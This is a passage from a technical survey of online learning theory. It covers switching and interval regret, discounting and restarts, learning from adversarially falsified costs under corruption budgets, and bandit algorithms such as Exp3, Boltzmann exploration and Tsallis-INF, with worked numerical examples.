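To bound the switching regret, one can start from the learner's discounted regret, in which a round s steps back counts with weight β^s. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, build on an identity that Ahn and colleagues found in 2024 while studying Adam, a common method for training neural networks. Let D_t(i) be the discounted regret against option i after round t. Each round's discounted regret equals the new round's regret plus β times the old value, so the plain regret in round t is D_t(i) − β × D_{t−1}(i). Let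 i be the comparator's option in each round and add up all the rounds. The switching regret is then the sum of three parts:

- (1−β) times the sum of the discounted regrets D_t over the game,
- β times the final D_T,
- for each switch, β times the gap between the discounted scores of the new and the old option.

For discounted exponential weights at a constant rate η, the earlier proof for falling rates gives D_t ≤ (ln K)/η + η/(8(1−β)), which is √(½ m ln K) at the best rate, where m = 1/(1−β) is the memory. A gap between discounted scores is at most about m. Apart from the small final term, the switching regret is at most

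T × √(ln K/(2m)) + S × m.

A short memory raises the first term and a long one raises the second. The best m is of order (T/S)^(2/3), which gives a bound of order S^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For a fixed number of switches, this is worse than fixed share, which achieves order √T up to logarithms. A better proof would not close this gap, because alternating costs, small steady differences and switches each cause high regret at different settings of the rate and the memory, and no setting avoids it for all three.

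### Restarts

Restarting every M rounds leads to the same trade-off. The regret is at most √(½ M ln K) in a block without a switch and at most M in a block with one. Adding up the blocks gives T × √(ln K/(2M)) + S × M again.

With two options and one switch in 10,000 rounds, the best block length is about 205. The table compares the methods on the one-switch game. All methods except the one in the first row use settings suited to one switch in 10,000 rounds.

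| Learner | Settings | Total cost in the example | Guaranteed switching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-score, falling rate | 2√(ln 2/t) | 4,960 | none below 2,500 |
| Gradient descent, step-by-step | step 0.0112 | 57 | 112 |
| Fixed share | rate 0.096, share 0.0001 | 85 | 241 |
| Discounting | memory of 205 rounds, rate 0.16 | 147 | about 620 |
| Restarts | every 205 rounds, rate 0.16 | 300 | about 620 |

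Restarting is the worst of the four remedies here because the learner has to relearn the same fact 49 times. Its one practical advantage is that it works with any learner, including one whose internals nobody can change.

Pruning is a more selective form of forgetting. In gradient methods, a total-score learner can keep its running sum but remove the surplus evidence whenever the sum has pushed the learner past the edge of its region. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2025) do this in *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader*, and Xie and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as optimal for general convex costs.

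### What a bounded memory gives up

Discounting with a constant β and restarting at a constant interval both keep adding regret, however long the learner runs. Suppose a learner can use only the last 100 rounds. In every round one of two options has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, and the better option has cost 0 in 55% of rounds. If the learner has no other clue, the best it can do is to choose whichever option had the lower total cost over the last 100 rounds. Chance makes that the wrong one about 16% of the time, and each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the learner's cost on average. Its regret therefore grows by about 0.016 per round, reaching about 16,000 after a million rounds. The falling rate 2√(ln 2/t) with full scores guarantees regret of at most 833 over the same million rounds.

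If the learner remembers M rounds, the adversary can set the difference between the options to about 1/√M, and the loss is then about 0.16/√M per round forever. This is why Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that a discounted guarantee is meaningful only if the sum of the discount weights grows without limit as the game goes on.

How a learner discards old costs matters, as well as how many rounds it remembers. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) reports a result of Schneider and Vodrahalli about exponential weights applied to a sliding window of the last T/10 rounds. With two options, for any learning rate, some sequence of costs gives this learner regret proportional to T. Restarting every T/10 rounds instead keeps the regret at order √T. The sliding window is vulnerable because it drops old costs one at a time, and an adversary can foresee when each will be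 dropped.

A learner can limit the loss from forgetting and still follow a changing best option if its memory grows more slowly than the number of rounds played. With a memory of about √t rounds at round t, the average loss per round from forgetting shrinks to zero, and the learner takes only about √t rounds to adjust after each switch.

### Guarantees on every interval at once

The learner can avoid picking one memory length by aiming for low regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds, compared with the best option for that stretch. This stricter aim covers the whole game, so it includes the guarantee against a fixed option. If the regret on each stretch of τ rounds is at most B√τ, adding up the S+1 stretches between switches gives a switching regret of at most B√((S+1)T), for every S at once. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that a bound on switching regret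 doesn't always imply a bound on every stretch.

Fixed share already does some of this. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) bounds its regret on any interval by order √(T ln(KT)), for K options and T rounds, when its settings are tuned for the whole game. With two options and 10,000 rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' version of the bound is about 233, so it guarantees nothing on stretches shorter than that. If the settings are instead tuned for stretches of up to 100 rounds, the bound on each stretch is about 17.7, but the total over the game's hundred stretches is about 1,770.

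Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, cover intervals of all lengths by running many copies of a learner. Each copy runs for one interval, whose length is a power of two and which starts at a multiple of that length. About log₂ t copies are active in round t, or 14 near round 10,000. A master rule treats the copies as options and weights them with the same update that Gaillard and colleagues use, which gives each option its own rate. It then follows one copy, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. A copy's rate is 1 divided by the square root of its interval's length, capped at ½, so copies with short intervals gain and lose weight quickly.

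Any stretch breaks up into such intervals. Rounds 5 to 14, for example, are made up of round 5, rounds 6–7, rounds 8–11, rounds 12–13 and round 14. The lengths rise and then fall geometrically, so their square roots add up to at most a constant times the square root of the stretch's length. On each interval, the master does almost as well as the copy that runs on it, and that copy does almost as well as the best option. A copy that starts soon after a switch uses none of the old costs, so the learner does not have to unlearn anything.

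The proved constants are impractically large. The bound contains the term 40 × ln(s+1) × √τ for a stretch of τ rounds ending in round s, and this is smaller than τ only for stretches of more than about 250,000 rounds. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes how a later master rule, based on betting on coin tosses, improved √τ × ln T to √(τ ln T). Even with that rule, the constants that *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) gives for gradient descent copies amount to about 81√τ when T is 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for stretches under 6,600 rounds.

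Yang and colleagues also show that interval guarantees remove the need to choose a discount factor. The discounted regret against a fixed option is a weighted average of the regrets over all stretches that end in the current round. A stretch of τ rounds has weight (1−β) × β^(τ−1), except for the longest stretch, which has a different weight. Since √τ is concave, a bound of B√τ on every interval of τ rounds gives a discounted regret of at most B/√(1−β) for every β at once. Combining copies of a learner with different discounts directly is awkward, because each copy's guarantee weights the rounds differently, while a master rule such as exponential weights needs a common measure. A year earlier, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025) needed a special master rule in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* to get the same rate over a limited range of discounts.

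With bandit feedback, Daniely and colleagues prove that no learner can have this kind of guarantee on every interval.

### When the number of changes is unknown

Fixed share needs a rate and a share that suit S, which nobody knows beforehand. With full information, the learner can handle this by running five copies of fixed share on the same two options, all with a share of 1/10,000, and with rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A sixth rule, plain exponential weights with a constant rate, treats the copies as its options. It adds at most √(½ × 10,000 × ln 5), or about 90, to the regret of the best copy. The sixth rule only has to be compared with the best single copy, because the copies themselves handle the switches between the two options.

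| Switches in 10,000 rounds | Best copy's rate | Bound on switching regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 331 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 842 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2,330 | 0.23 |

A single run of one learner achieves all the bounds. Without copies, each row would need its own settings. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama describe the same two-layer construction for gradient descent, with a grid over possible path lengths, as the standard way to handle an unknown amount of change.

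Combining copies can fail when the learner's region is unbounded. Jacobsen and Cutkosky prove that total-score learners then have regret of at least order P_T × √T on a sequence that does not depend on the learner. All the copies can therefore do badly on the same costs, leaving the master rule no good copy to choose. Jacobsen and Cutkosky avoid this with a step-by-step method that pulls the learner back towards its starting point, much as stabilisation does.

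The learner may also not know how long the game will last. *Expert Hidden Markov Models* describes trackers whose switching rate falls over time and whose running time is within a constant factor of fixed share's.

### How small can switching regret be?

When fair coin tosses set the costs, a comparator that may switch after round 5,000 picks the luckier option in each half, and gains about 0.4 × √5,000 = 28 in each, or 56 in all. No learner can prevent this. Gokcesu and Kozat prove the general version. For costs of 0 and 1, every learner has a switching regret of at least

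√(T × (S+1) × ⌊log₂ K⌋/8)

on some sequence, as long as (S+1) × ⌊log₂ K⌋ is at most T. The half-brackets mean rounding down. For the one-switch game this is 50.

The gap between 50 and fixed share's 241 comes mostly from the term for the date of the switch, which adds a factor of about √(ln T). With two options the factor is unnecessary, since gradient descent has a bound of 112. Gokcesu and Kozat aim to remove it for many options as well. They replace the mixing with a truncation that keeps every probability above a floor, and report a guarantee that matches their lower bound up to a constant.

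The date of a switch does matter when the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives the lower bound for a comparator that makes S switches among m of the K options over T rounds. It is of order m ln(K/m) + S ln m + S ln(T/S). The first term comes from finding the m useful options, the second from choosing among them at each switch, and the third from finding the dates of the switches. With 1,000 options, 50 switches, 10,000 rounds and a comparator that keeps returning to the same three options, the terms are 17, 55 and 265. If every switch could go to any of the 1,000 options, the first two terms would be replaced by 51 × ln 1,000, or 352. Plain fixed share cannot take advantage of the smaller set because it redistributes probability equally among all 1,000 options,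 whereas Bousquet and Warmuth's 2002 method redistributes it to options that did well in the past.

### Costs that curve

All the √T terms in this section come from the overshoot of η/8 per round, which requires a lower rate in longer games. For some costs, there is no overshoot. Suppose the options are forecasters who each name a number between 0 and 1, the learner predicts the weighted average of their forecasts, and the cost is the squared error. Then exp(−½ × cost) is concave in the prediction, a property called exp-concavity, so the learner's cost never exceeds the mix loss at a rate of ½. The rate can therefore stay at ½ however long the game runs. For one switch between two forecasters in 10,000 rounds, fixed share's bound falls from 241 to 11.6/½, or about 23.

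Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, pair such a constant rate with a share that falls slightly faster than 1/t. The learner doesn't need to know T or S. With two forecasters, its regret is at most about 59 on every interval that ends by round 10,000. So with curved costs, one learner can track changes and keep its guarantee against a fixed forecaster without decaying its learning rate.

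The harder case is a comparator that drifts through a continuous space, such as the coefficients of a regression. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama apply fixed share to a whole distribution over the coefficients. In each round the learner keeps a fraction 1 − 1/T of the updated distribution and mixes in 1/T of the normal distribution it started from. The regret is of order d × T^(1/3) × P_T^(2/3), up to logarithms, where d is the number of coefficients and P_T is the path length, which the learner does not need to know. For T = 10,000 and a path length of 1, T^(1/3) × P_T^(2/3) is about 22, while the general convex rate √(T(1+P_T)) is about 141. Earlier results had d^(10/3) in place of d, which for ten coefficients is 2,154 instead of 10. The best known lower bound has only d^(1/3). The computation per round grows in proportion to T for least squares and like a higher power of T for logistic regression.

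Discounting also does better on curved costs than on linear ones. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) bounds the regret of a regression with a memory of h rounds by order dT/h + h × P_T, leaving out logarithms. A memory of √(dT/P_T) rounds is best and gives regret of order √(dT × P_T). Because P_T is unknown, the method runs copies with different memories and weights them by their results. Xie and colleagues use the discounted identity to reach a bound of the same form, but they measure the comparator's movement by how much its costs change rather than how far it moves. For regression with unbounded coefficients, that rate is the best possible.

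The simple sum over stretches does not settle how interval guarantees relate in general to guarantees against a drifting comparator. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) describes that relationship as still unclear, so some methods aim for both guarantees directly. For exp-concave costs in d dimensions and a comparator that moves among a few points, an impractically slow method has regret of order d + S up to logarithms, while the known fast methods have order d × S. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* leaves open how far a fast method can close that gap.

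## What happens when the learner is shown false costs?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner sees the costs it incurs, even if an adversary sets those costs however it likes. A stronger adversary can also falsify what the learner sees. The learner still incurs the true cost c(t,i) of the option it chooses, but the cost reported to it may differ. Malicious users of a recommendation system do this when they submit false ratings, because the true cost to the operator depends on how well the system serves everyone else.

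The bound √(T ln K) holds for every sequence of costs, so it holds for the reported ones. The learner therefore does almost as well as the best option when measured by the reported costs, but this guarantees nothing about its true costs if the two are unrelated. Researchers therefore limit the falsification to a budget C, which the learner usually doesn't know. The adversary chooses these errors to mislead the learner, whereas *Prediction with expert advice under additive noise* (Bhatt and Kostina, 2025) studies random noise in the reports.

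### Two ways to count the budget

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, add up the largest falsification in each round. Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, add up each option's falsifications separately and require every option's total to be at most C. If there are 1,000 options and the adversary misreports the cost of a different one by 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, the per-round budget is 1,000 and the per-option budget is 1. With K options, the per-round budget can be up to K times the per-option budget.

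Under a per-round budget of C, the learner's true and reported total costs differ by at most C, whatever probabilities it chooses. The same holds for any single option, so the learner's regret on the true costs is at most 2C more than its regret on the reported costs. With the falling rate 2√(ln K/t), this gives a bound of √(T ln K) + 2C at every round T, even if the adversary also chooses the true costs. For ten options, 10,000 rounds and C = 100, the bound is 352, compared with 152 for accurate reports.

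So regret per round still vanishes if C is a vanishing fraction of T, but it can't vanish in general if C is proportional to T. An example from Amir and colleagues shows why. One of two options always costs 0 and the other always costs 1, and a coin toss decides which is which. The adversary reports a cost of 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner can't tell the options apart in those rounds, so its expected regret over them is C/2. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) restates a similar additive guarantee for gradient methods in a bounded region, of order √T + k, where k is the amount of corruption.

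### Random costs and a per-round budget

If the true costs are random and the best option's mean is lower than every other's by at least Δ, exponential weights has regret far below √T when all reports are true. Amir and colleagues prove that it keeps this advantage when some reports are false. With the rate √(ln K/t) in the total-score form, its expected regret is of order (ln K)/Δ + C however long the game lasts, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ or C.

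Their argument is simplest at the constant rate η = Δ/2. A standard bound limits regret on the reported costs to (ln K)/η plus η times a sum, over rounds and options, of each option's probability times its squared difference in reported cost from the best option. That square is at most 1, and it is zero for the best option itself. Each unit of probability on any other option adds at least Δ to the true regret R, so the sum is at most R/Δ. Adding 2C to convert reported regret into true regret gives

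R ≤ (ln K)/η + 2C + (η/Δ) × R.

At η = Δ/2, the last term is R/2, and moving it to the left gives R ≤ 4(ln K)/Δ + 4C, which is 492 for ten options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100. The falling rate doesn't require the learner to know Δ, but its proven bound has large constants, about 1,744 on (ln K)/Δ and 32 on C. In the same example, this bound improves on the general one only after several hundred million rounds.

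An example with two options shows why the damage is about C and not C/Δ. Option A has a mean cost of 0.45 and option B a mean cost of 0.55. For the first 100 rounds, the adversary reports a cost of 1 for A and 0 for B, and afterwards it reports the true costs. B's false lead of 100 shrinks by 0.1 per round, so a total-score learner takes about 1,000 more rounds to return to A. Each of those rounds adds 0.1 to its regret, so the recovery adds about 100. A smaller gap makes the recovery longer, but each round adds proportionally less regret.

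The step-by-step form recovers much more slowly because it weights the false early reports by high learning rates and the honest later ones by low learning rates. The table gives results for η_t = 1/√t, with each honest report set to its average.

| Form | Round in which A regains the lead | Regret on true costs | Regret on reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-score | about 1,100 | 126 | 19 |
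| Step-by-step | about 10,600 | 1,070 | 960 |

Amir and colleagues prove that the step-by-step form's regret is at least of order C/Δ on inputs of this kind, except at very small gaps, where their lower bound grows exponentially in √C. On random costs that have not been falsified, its regret also stays bounded, and it beat the total-score form in their simulations, which used two options and gaps between 0.05 and 0.4. When they falsified the costs in the first rounds, the total-score form did far better than the step-by-step form.

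### True regret and reported regret

The last two columns of the table differ because, in the first 100 rounds, the reports assign A costs that it never had. According to the reports, a learner that follows B in those rounds ends up about 100 ahead of A. While recovering, the total-score learner loses a little more than 100, and the step-by-step learner loses roughly ten times as much.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, points out that either measure can be the right one. If someone tampers with a spam filter itself, its bad decisions have real consequences, so the altered costs matter. If someone only mislabels the messages that the operator uses to grade the filters, the unaltered costs matter.

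Measured on the altered costs, the added regret grows only with the square root of C. For the rate √(8 ln K/t), Ito proves a bound of

33 + 100(ln K)/Δ + 10√(C(ln K)/Δ),

so a fourfold increase in C only doubles the last term. Rates based on the variance of the costs, and Gaillard and colleagues' method with a separate rate for each option, have bounds of the same order.

Ito also proves that no learner can improve on this order. In the proof, the adversary narrows the gap between the options without reversing their order. With K = 10 options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, it can reduce the gap to about 0.015 for 10,000 rounds, because the change is less than 0.1 per round and the total stays within C. Finding the best option at a gap of 0.015 takes about (ln K)/0.015² rounds, which is also about 10,000. The learner therefore loses around 0.015 per round throughout, or about 150 in total, up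 to a constant factor.

This square-root bound implies the result of Amir and colleagues, but their result doesn't imply the bound. The implication holds because the two measures of regret differ by at most 2C, and √(C(ln K)/Δ) is at most the average of C and (ln K)/Δ. The example in which both options appear to cost nothing shows that the added regret on the true costs must still be of order C.

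Ito's bounds don't need random costs. They need only one option for which every learner's regret is at least Δ times the total probability the learner places on other options, minus C. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses the same condition for costs that may have no upper limit.

### A budget for each option

Papagiannis and colleagues assume that one option has a true total cost of zero, and they measure the learner's own true total cost. The adversary chooses everything else, including the order in which it uses each option's budget. It can falsify the cost of whichever option the learner favours and switch when the learner switches, so the learner's true cost can exceed its reported cost by much more than C.

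An adversary can make any learner incur an expected cost of about ½ × C × log₂ K, where K is the number of options. The game runs in stretches of C rounds. In each stretch, a random half of the remaining options truly cost 1, but the adversary reports 0 for all the remaining options. The learner can only guess which ones are bad, so its expected cost is at least ½ per round. At the end of the stretch, the adversary reveals the bad half, and those options cost 1 from then on. Each option's reports are false in at most one stretch, or C rounds. With 1,024 options and C = 1,000, there are ten stretches and the expected cost is at least 5,000.

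A learner that knows C can come close to this by dropping each option once its total reported cost exceeds C and choosing evenly among the rest. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that this learner's cost is at most (2C+1) ln K + 2C, or about 15,900 in this example.

Budgets of this kind arise in classification with noisy labels. Suppose one of 1,000 rules always gives the right answer, but each label the learner sees is flipped with probability at most ¼. The learner grades the rules by comparing them with one another. With 99% probability, no rule's grade is more than 92 below its true number of errors, while the perfect rule's grade is at most 92. The learner's expected number of mistakes is then bounded however long the game lasts, even if the learner doesn't know how often labels are flipped.

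### Exponential weights at a fixed rate

Exponential weights does worse than elimination if its rate is too high. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, prove that at any fixed rate η its true cost is at most of order

(ln K)/η + ηC² + C ln K.

The proof bounds how much the adversary can gain by falsifying costs. The adversary can hide at most C of each option's true cost, and it gains most by doing so when the learner's probability of choosing that option peaks. The hidden cost is therefore at most C times the sum of all the options' peak probabilities. This sum is roughly the number of options that become the learner's favourite at some point. The total weight must fall substantially before each change of favourite, but it can never fall below exp(−ηC), because the perfect option's total reported cost is at most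 C. The sum of the peaks is therefore at most about 1 + ln K + ηC.

An adversary can force the ηC² term, up to a factor of ln K. In the construction by Papagiannis and colleagues, the adversary first uses up the perfect option's budget by reporting a cost of 1 for it in C rounds, which reduces its weight to exp(−ηC). It then picks a new decoy for each stretch of C rounds. For the first (ln K)/η rounds of a stretch, it reports a cost of 1 for every option except the perfect one and the decoy. The decoy then outweighs all the other options. For the rest of the stretch, the decoy truly costs 1 but is reported as costing 0, and the other options cost nothing. The learner incurs about ½ or more per round, and the adversary can repeat this about ηC/ln K times. With η = 1, 1,024 options and C = 1,000, there are about 140 decoys and the total cost is about 70,000.

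Setting η = 1/C makes the upper bound of order C ln K, which matches the lower bound that holds for every learner. The learner has to know C to choose this rate.

### Restarting with a larger guess

Sima and colleagues estimate C from the reports. The perfect option's reported total is at most C, so the lowest reported total cannot exceed C. The learner starts with a guess of 1 for C and sets its rate to 1 divided by the guess. Whenever the lowest reported total reaches twice the guess, the learner takes that total as its new guess, resets all its weights to be equal, and continues at the new, lower rate.

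This is a version of the doubling trick that restarts based on the reports rather than on elapsed time. It restarts at most about log₂ C times, or ten times for C = 1,000. The adversary might use most of its budget after any one restart, so the proof adds a term of order C ln K for each stretch, for a total of order C × ln C × ln K. Sima and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove the factor ln C.

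The same method works if the best option's true total cost L* is above zero, but the guarantee is weaker, with regret at most of order C√L* + C ln(L* + C) ln K. Falsification multiplies the √L* term in this bound, whereas under a per-round budget it only adds 2C to the regret.

### Rates that adapt without restarting

A smoother alternative is to keep the weights and lower the rate as the lowest reported total rises, as self-confident rates do. Sima and colleagues prove that this can fail. For every β between 1 and 3/2 and every rule that computes the rate from past reports, some budget C and sequence of costs make the learner's true cost at least of order C^β. When K and C are large and each is at most a fixed power of the other, C^β exceeds C ln K, even if C ln K is multiplied by extra logarithmic factors.

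The construction has two phases. In this example, β = 4/3 and there are 4,096 options. Every 256th option is special, for a total of 16. The first phase lasts 4,096 rounds. Option k has a reported cost of 0 before round k and 1 from round k onwards, so higher-numbered options end the phase with lower reported totals.

If the learner's rates during this phase add up to less than ln K over some stretch between neighbouring special options, the learner keeps choosing options with a reported cost of 1 for too long, while some other option has almost no reported cost. The adversary then sets the true cost of the current best option to 0 and makes all other reports true. This uses very little budget, and the learner's true cost is large by comparison.

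If the rates in every stretch add up to at least ln K, each special option ends the first phase with at least K times the weight of the special option before it. In the second phase the adversary works through the special options from heaviest to lightest. For 4,096 rounds the heaviest option truly costs 1, but the adversary reports a cost of 0 for every special option, so their relative weights don't change. The learner keeps at least half its probability on options that truly cost 1. Then the adversary reports the heaviest option's cost honestly, the learner abandons it, and the adversary repeats the process with the next heaviest. The last option it reaches is the perfect one. The learner incurs a cost of at least 2,048 in each of fifteen blocks, or 30,720 in total, while the budget is at most 8,192.

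In general, the cost is about K^β/2 with a budget of at most 2K. For β = 4/3, K^β/2 exceeds 2K ln K only if K, the number of options, is more than about 100,000, so the lower bound concerns very large games. The bound does not extend past β = 3/2 because the stretches between special options would be too short for the first phase to penalize a learner with low rates.

Restarting works better because it erases the ladder of unequal weights. The learner builds this ladder early, at high rates, before it can tell from the reports that C is large. Lowering the rate later affects only new costs, and the reported costs are the same for all the special options, so the old differences remain. After a restart, the remaining special options have equal weights. Once the learner has again ruled out the other options, it splits its probability evenly among, say, 15 special options, and the one that truly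 costs 1 adds only 1/15 to the expected cost per round.

This explanation depends on the step-by-step form, the only form Sima and colleagues use in the proof. They present the theorem as covering every adaptive rate, including self-confident ones, but they prove nothing about the total-score form, in which a falling rate shrinks old differences too.

The construction does defeat some total-score learners. The reported totals of neighbouring special options differ by 256, and a self-confident rate of √(ln K/(1 + lowest reported total)) stays above 0.045 throughout the 15 costly blocks. The learner is therefore always at least e^11.5, or about 100,000, times as likely to choose the top option as the next one down, and its cost is about 61,000.

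A total-score learner with the rate (ln K)/(1 + lowest reported total) mostly avoids this harm, and its cost on this construction is only of order C(ln K)². By block m, the top option's advantage in the exponent shrinks to about (ln K)/(m−1), so in a long ladder the learner soon spreads its probability over many special options. Sima and colleagues leave open whether other costs would defeat every total-score learner.

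They also ran three learners on the construction with β = 4/3, using 16 to 4,096 options and 20,000 rounds. The cost grew like C^1.07 for a fixed rate chosen with knowledge of C, like C^1.03 for restarts and like C^1.44 for the self-confident rate. With 2,048 or more options, the second phase takes more than 20,000 rounds, so the largest games tested only part of it.

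## What changes when only the chosen option's cost is seen?

A website that shows each visitor one of ten headlines learns whether the visitor clicked on that headline, but nothing about the other nine. Under this bandit feedback, the learner sees accurate costs only for the options it chooses. A falling learning rate still guarantees vanishing regret against every adversary, but with K options the bound is about √K times larger than under full information. Tracking a best option that changes becomes much harder, and a rate that suits full information can make the learner stop observing a good option.

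### Filling in the missing costs

The standard remedy is to estimate every option's cost in every round. If the learner draws option i, which it does with probability p(t,i), it records an estimated cost of c(t,i)/p(t,i) for that option and 0 for all others. This importance-weighted estimate is right on average, because p(t,i) × c(t,i)/p(t,i) = c(t,i).

A single estimate can be far off when the probability is low. The table is for an option that always costs 0.5.

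| Probability of choosing it | Estimate when chosen | Standard deviation per round | Rounds until the average estimate is typically within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 2,475 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |

Exp3, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002, runs exponential weights on the totals of these estimates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove its bound for a falling rate. Their proof differs from the full-information proof only in how it bounds the overshoot, the gap between expected cost and mix loss. Hoeffding's lemma bounded the overshoot by η_t/8 for costs between 0 and 1, but an estimate can be as large as 1/p(t,i). The looser inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 still applies, and it bounds the overshoot by η_t/2 times the sum over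 options i of p(t,i) × (estimate of i)².

Only the chosen option has a non-zero estimate, so that sum is at most 1/p(t,i) for the option i that the learner drew. The learner draws i with probability p(t,i), so the average over its draws is at most the sum of p(t,i) × 1/p(t,i), which is exactly K. Rare options have huge estimates, but the learner seldom draws them, and the two effects cancel. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". The average overshoot is therefore at most η_t × K/2, and the rest of the proof gives

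R_T ≤ (ln K)/η_T + (K/2) × (η_1 + … + η_T).

With η_t = √(ln K/(tK)), each part is at most √(TK ln K), so regret is at most 2√(TK ln K) at every T. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960, compared with 152 under full information. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that every learner has regret of at least √(TK)/20 on some input. The learner can try each option only about T/K times, which is too few to detect that one option is better than the rest by about √(K/T).

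These bounds compare the learner's expected cost with the lowest expected total of any single option. Against an oblivious adversary this is ordinary expected regret, but it is a poor guide to the regret in any single run. Even if the learner chooses uniformly at random with probability about 1/√T each round, the variance of an option's estimated total can be of order T^(3/2). Over 10,000 rounds, that gives a standard deviation of about 1,000, as large as the bound. A variant called Exp3.P adds a small bonus to each option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for rarely chosen options. In the same example, its regret is at most about 4,280 with 99% probability.

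### What happens to an option the learner has dropped

Suppose option A always costs ½, option B always costs 1, and B's probability has fallen to 1%. If the learner draws B, B's estimated score jumps by 100. At a constant rate of 0.05, this divides B's odds by e^5, or about 150, and cuts its probability to 0.007%. The learner then records a cost of 0 for B in every round it doesn't draw B, while A's estimated score rises by ½ per round, so B is back at 1% after about 200 rounds. The learner eventually returns to any unseen option in this way.

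The learning rate affects how far B's probability falls, but not how long it takes to recover, because the rate multiplies both the jump and the recovery. At a rate of 0.005, the same jump leaves B at 0.6%, and the learner has about a four in five chance of trying B again within the 200 rounds. At 0.05, the chance is one in three. A high early rate therefore makes the learner less likely to see B's next cost. This can't happen with full information, because the learner sees that cost whichever option it chose.

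The learner returns to other options automatically only if it totals costs. If it totals rewards instead, an unseen option gets an estimated reward of 0, and the current favourite's lead grows simply because the learner keeps choosing it. Seldin explains that the reward version therefore needs deliberate exploration, a small probability spread evenly over all options.

### Softmax of average rewards

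Many reinforcement learning programs don't use importance weights. They average each option's reward over the rounds in which they chose it, and pick option i with probability proportional to exp(η_t × average of i). This rule is called Boltzmann exploration. Its rate η_t has to rise over time because it multiplies averages instead of totals. If all options had been seen in every round, each total would be t times the average, so a rate of 1/√t on totals would be the same as a rate of √t on averages.

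*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that with random rewards no rising schedule works without prior knowledge. If two options' mean rewards differ by Δ, a rate that grows more slowly than ln(tΔ²)/Δ would make the learner choose the worse option too often, even if it knew both means exactly. Its regret would then exceed the attainable order, (ln T)/Δ.

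A rate above 2 ln t from the start fails for the opposite reason. Suppose one option always gives a reward of ½, and the better one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once, and with probability 0.4 the better option gives 0. Its average then stays at 0 until the learner tries it again. At a rate of 4 ln t, the probability of trying it again in round t is 1/(1+t²), which shrinks so fast that there is a 68% chance the learner never does. The learner therefore has a probability of about 0.27 of staying on the worse option forever, so its expected regret is at least 0.027 in every later round.

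For any gap below ½, the minimum useful rate eventually exceeds 2 ln t, so the two requirements conflict. Starting with a low rate helps only a little. If a schedule that doesn't depend on T eventually exceeds c ln t for some c above 2, the proof still gives a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of getting stuck.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule with regret of order K(ln T)/Δ², but it requires knowing both Δ and T. The rate is 1 for the first 16eK(ln T)/Δ² rounds and ln(tΔ²)/Δ afterwards. They call this schedule non-monotone, although the rate never falls. The schedule works because the cautious first phase gets longer as T grows. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that phase would last about 80,000 rounds, which is longer than the game.

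A better remedy gives each option its own rate. Softmax is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's η_t × average and choosing the option with the highest result. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration instead scales the noise for option i by 1/√(number of times the learner has chosen i), so a rarely tried option keeps a good chance of being tried again. Its regret is of order K(ln T)²/Δ, and at most 200σ√(KT) × ln K regardless of the gaps between the options' average rewards, where σ is ½ for rewards between 0 and 1. With ten options, the second bound falls below T only after about 530,000 rounds. Both guarantees apply only to random rewards.

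*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) contrasts the failing rule with gradient updates of a softmax, which converge to the best option. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) reports that the rule fails in problems with few options, and it studies a shared rate that rises logarithmically for problems with very many.

### A 1/√t rate for random and adversarial costs

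Exp3 is safe against an adversary but wasteful when costs are random, while rules designed for random costs can fail against an adversary. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, do well in both cases by changing the formula that turns estimated scores into probabilities. Their learner sets

p(t,i) = 4/[η_t × (estimated score of i − x)]²,

where x is the number below all the scores that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a lagging option falls with the square of its lag instead of exponentially. The name refers to Tsallis entropy, the penalty that leads to this formula.

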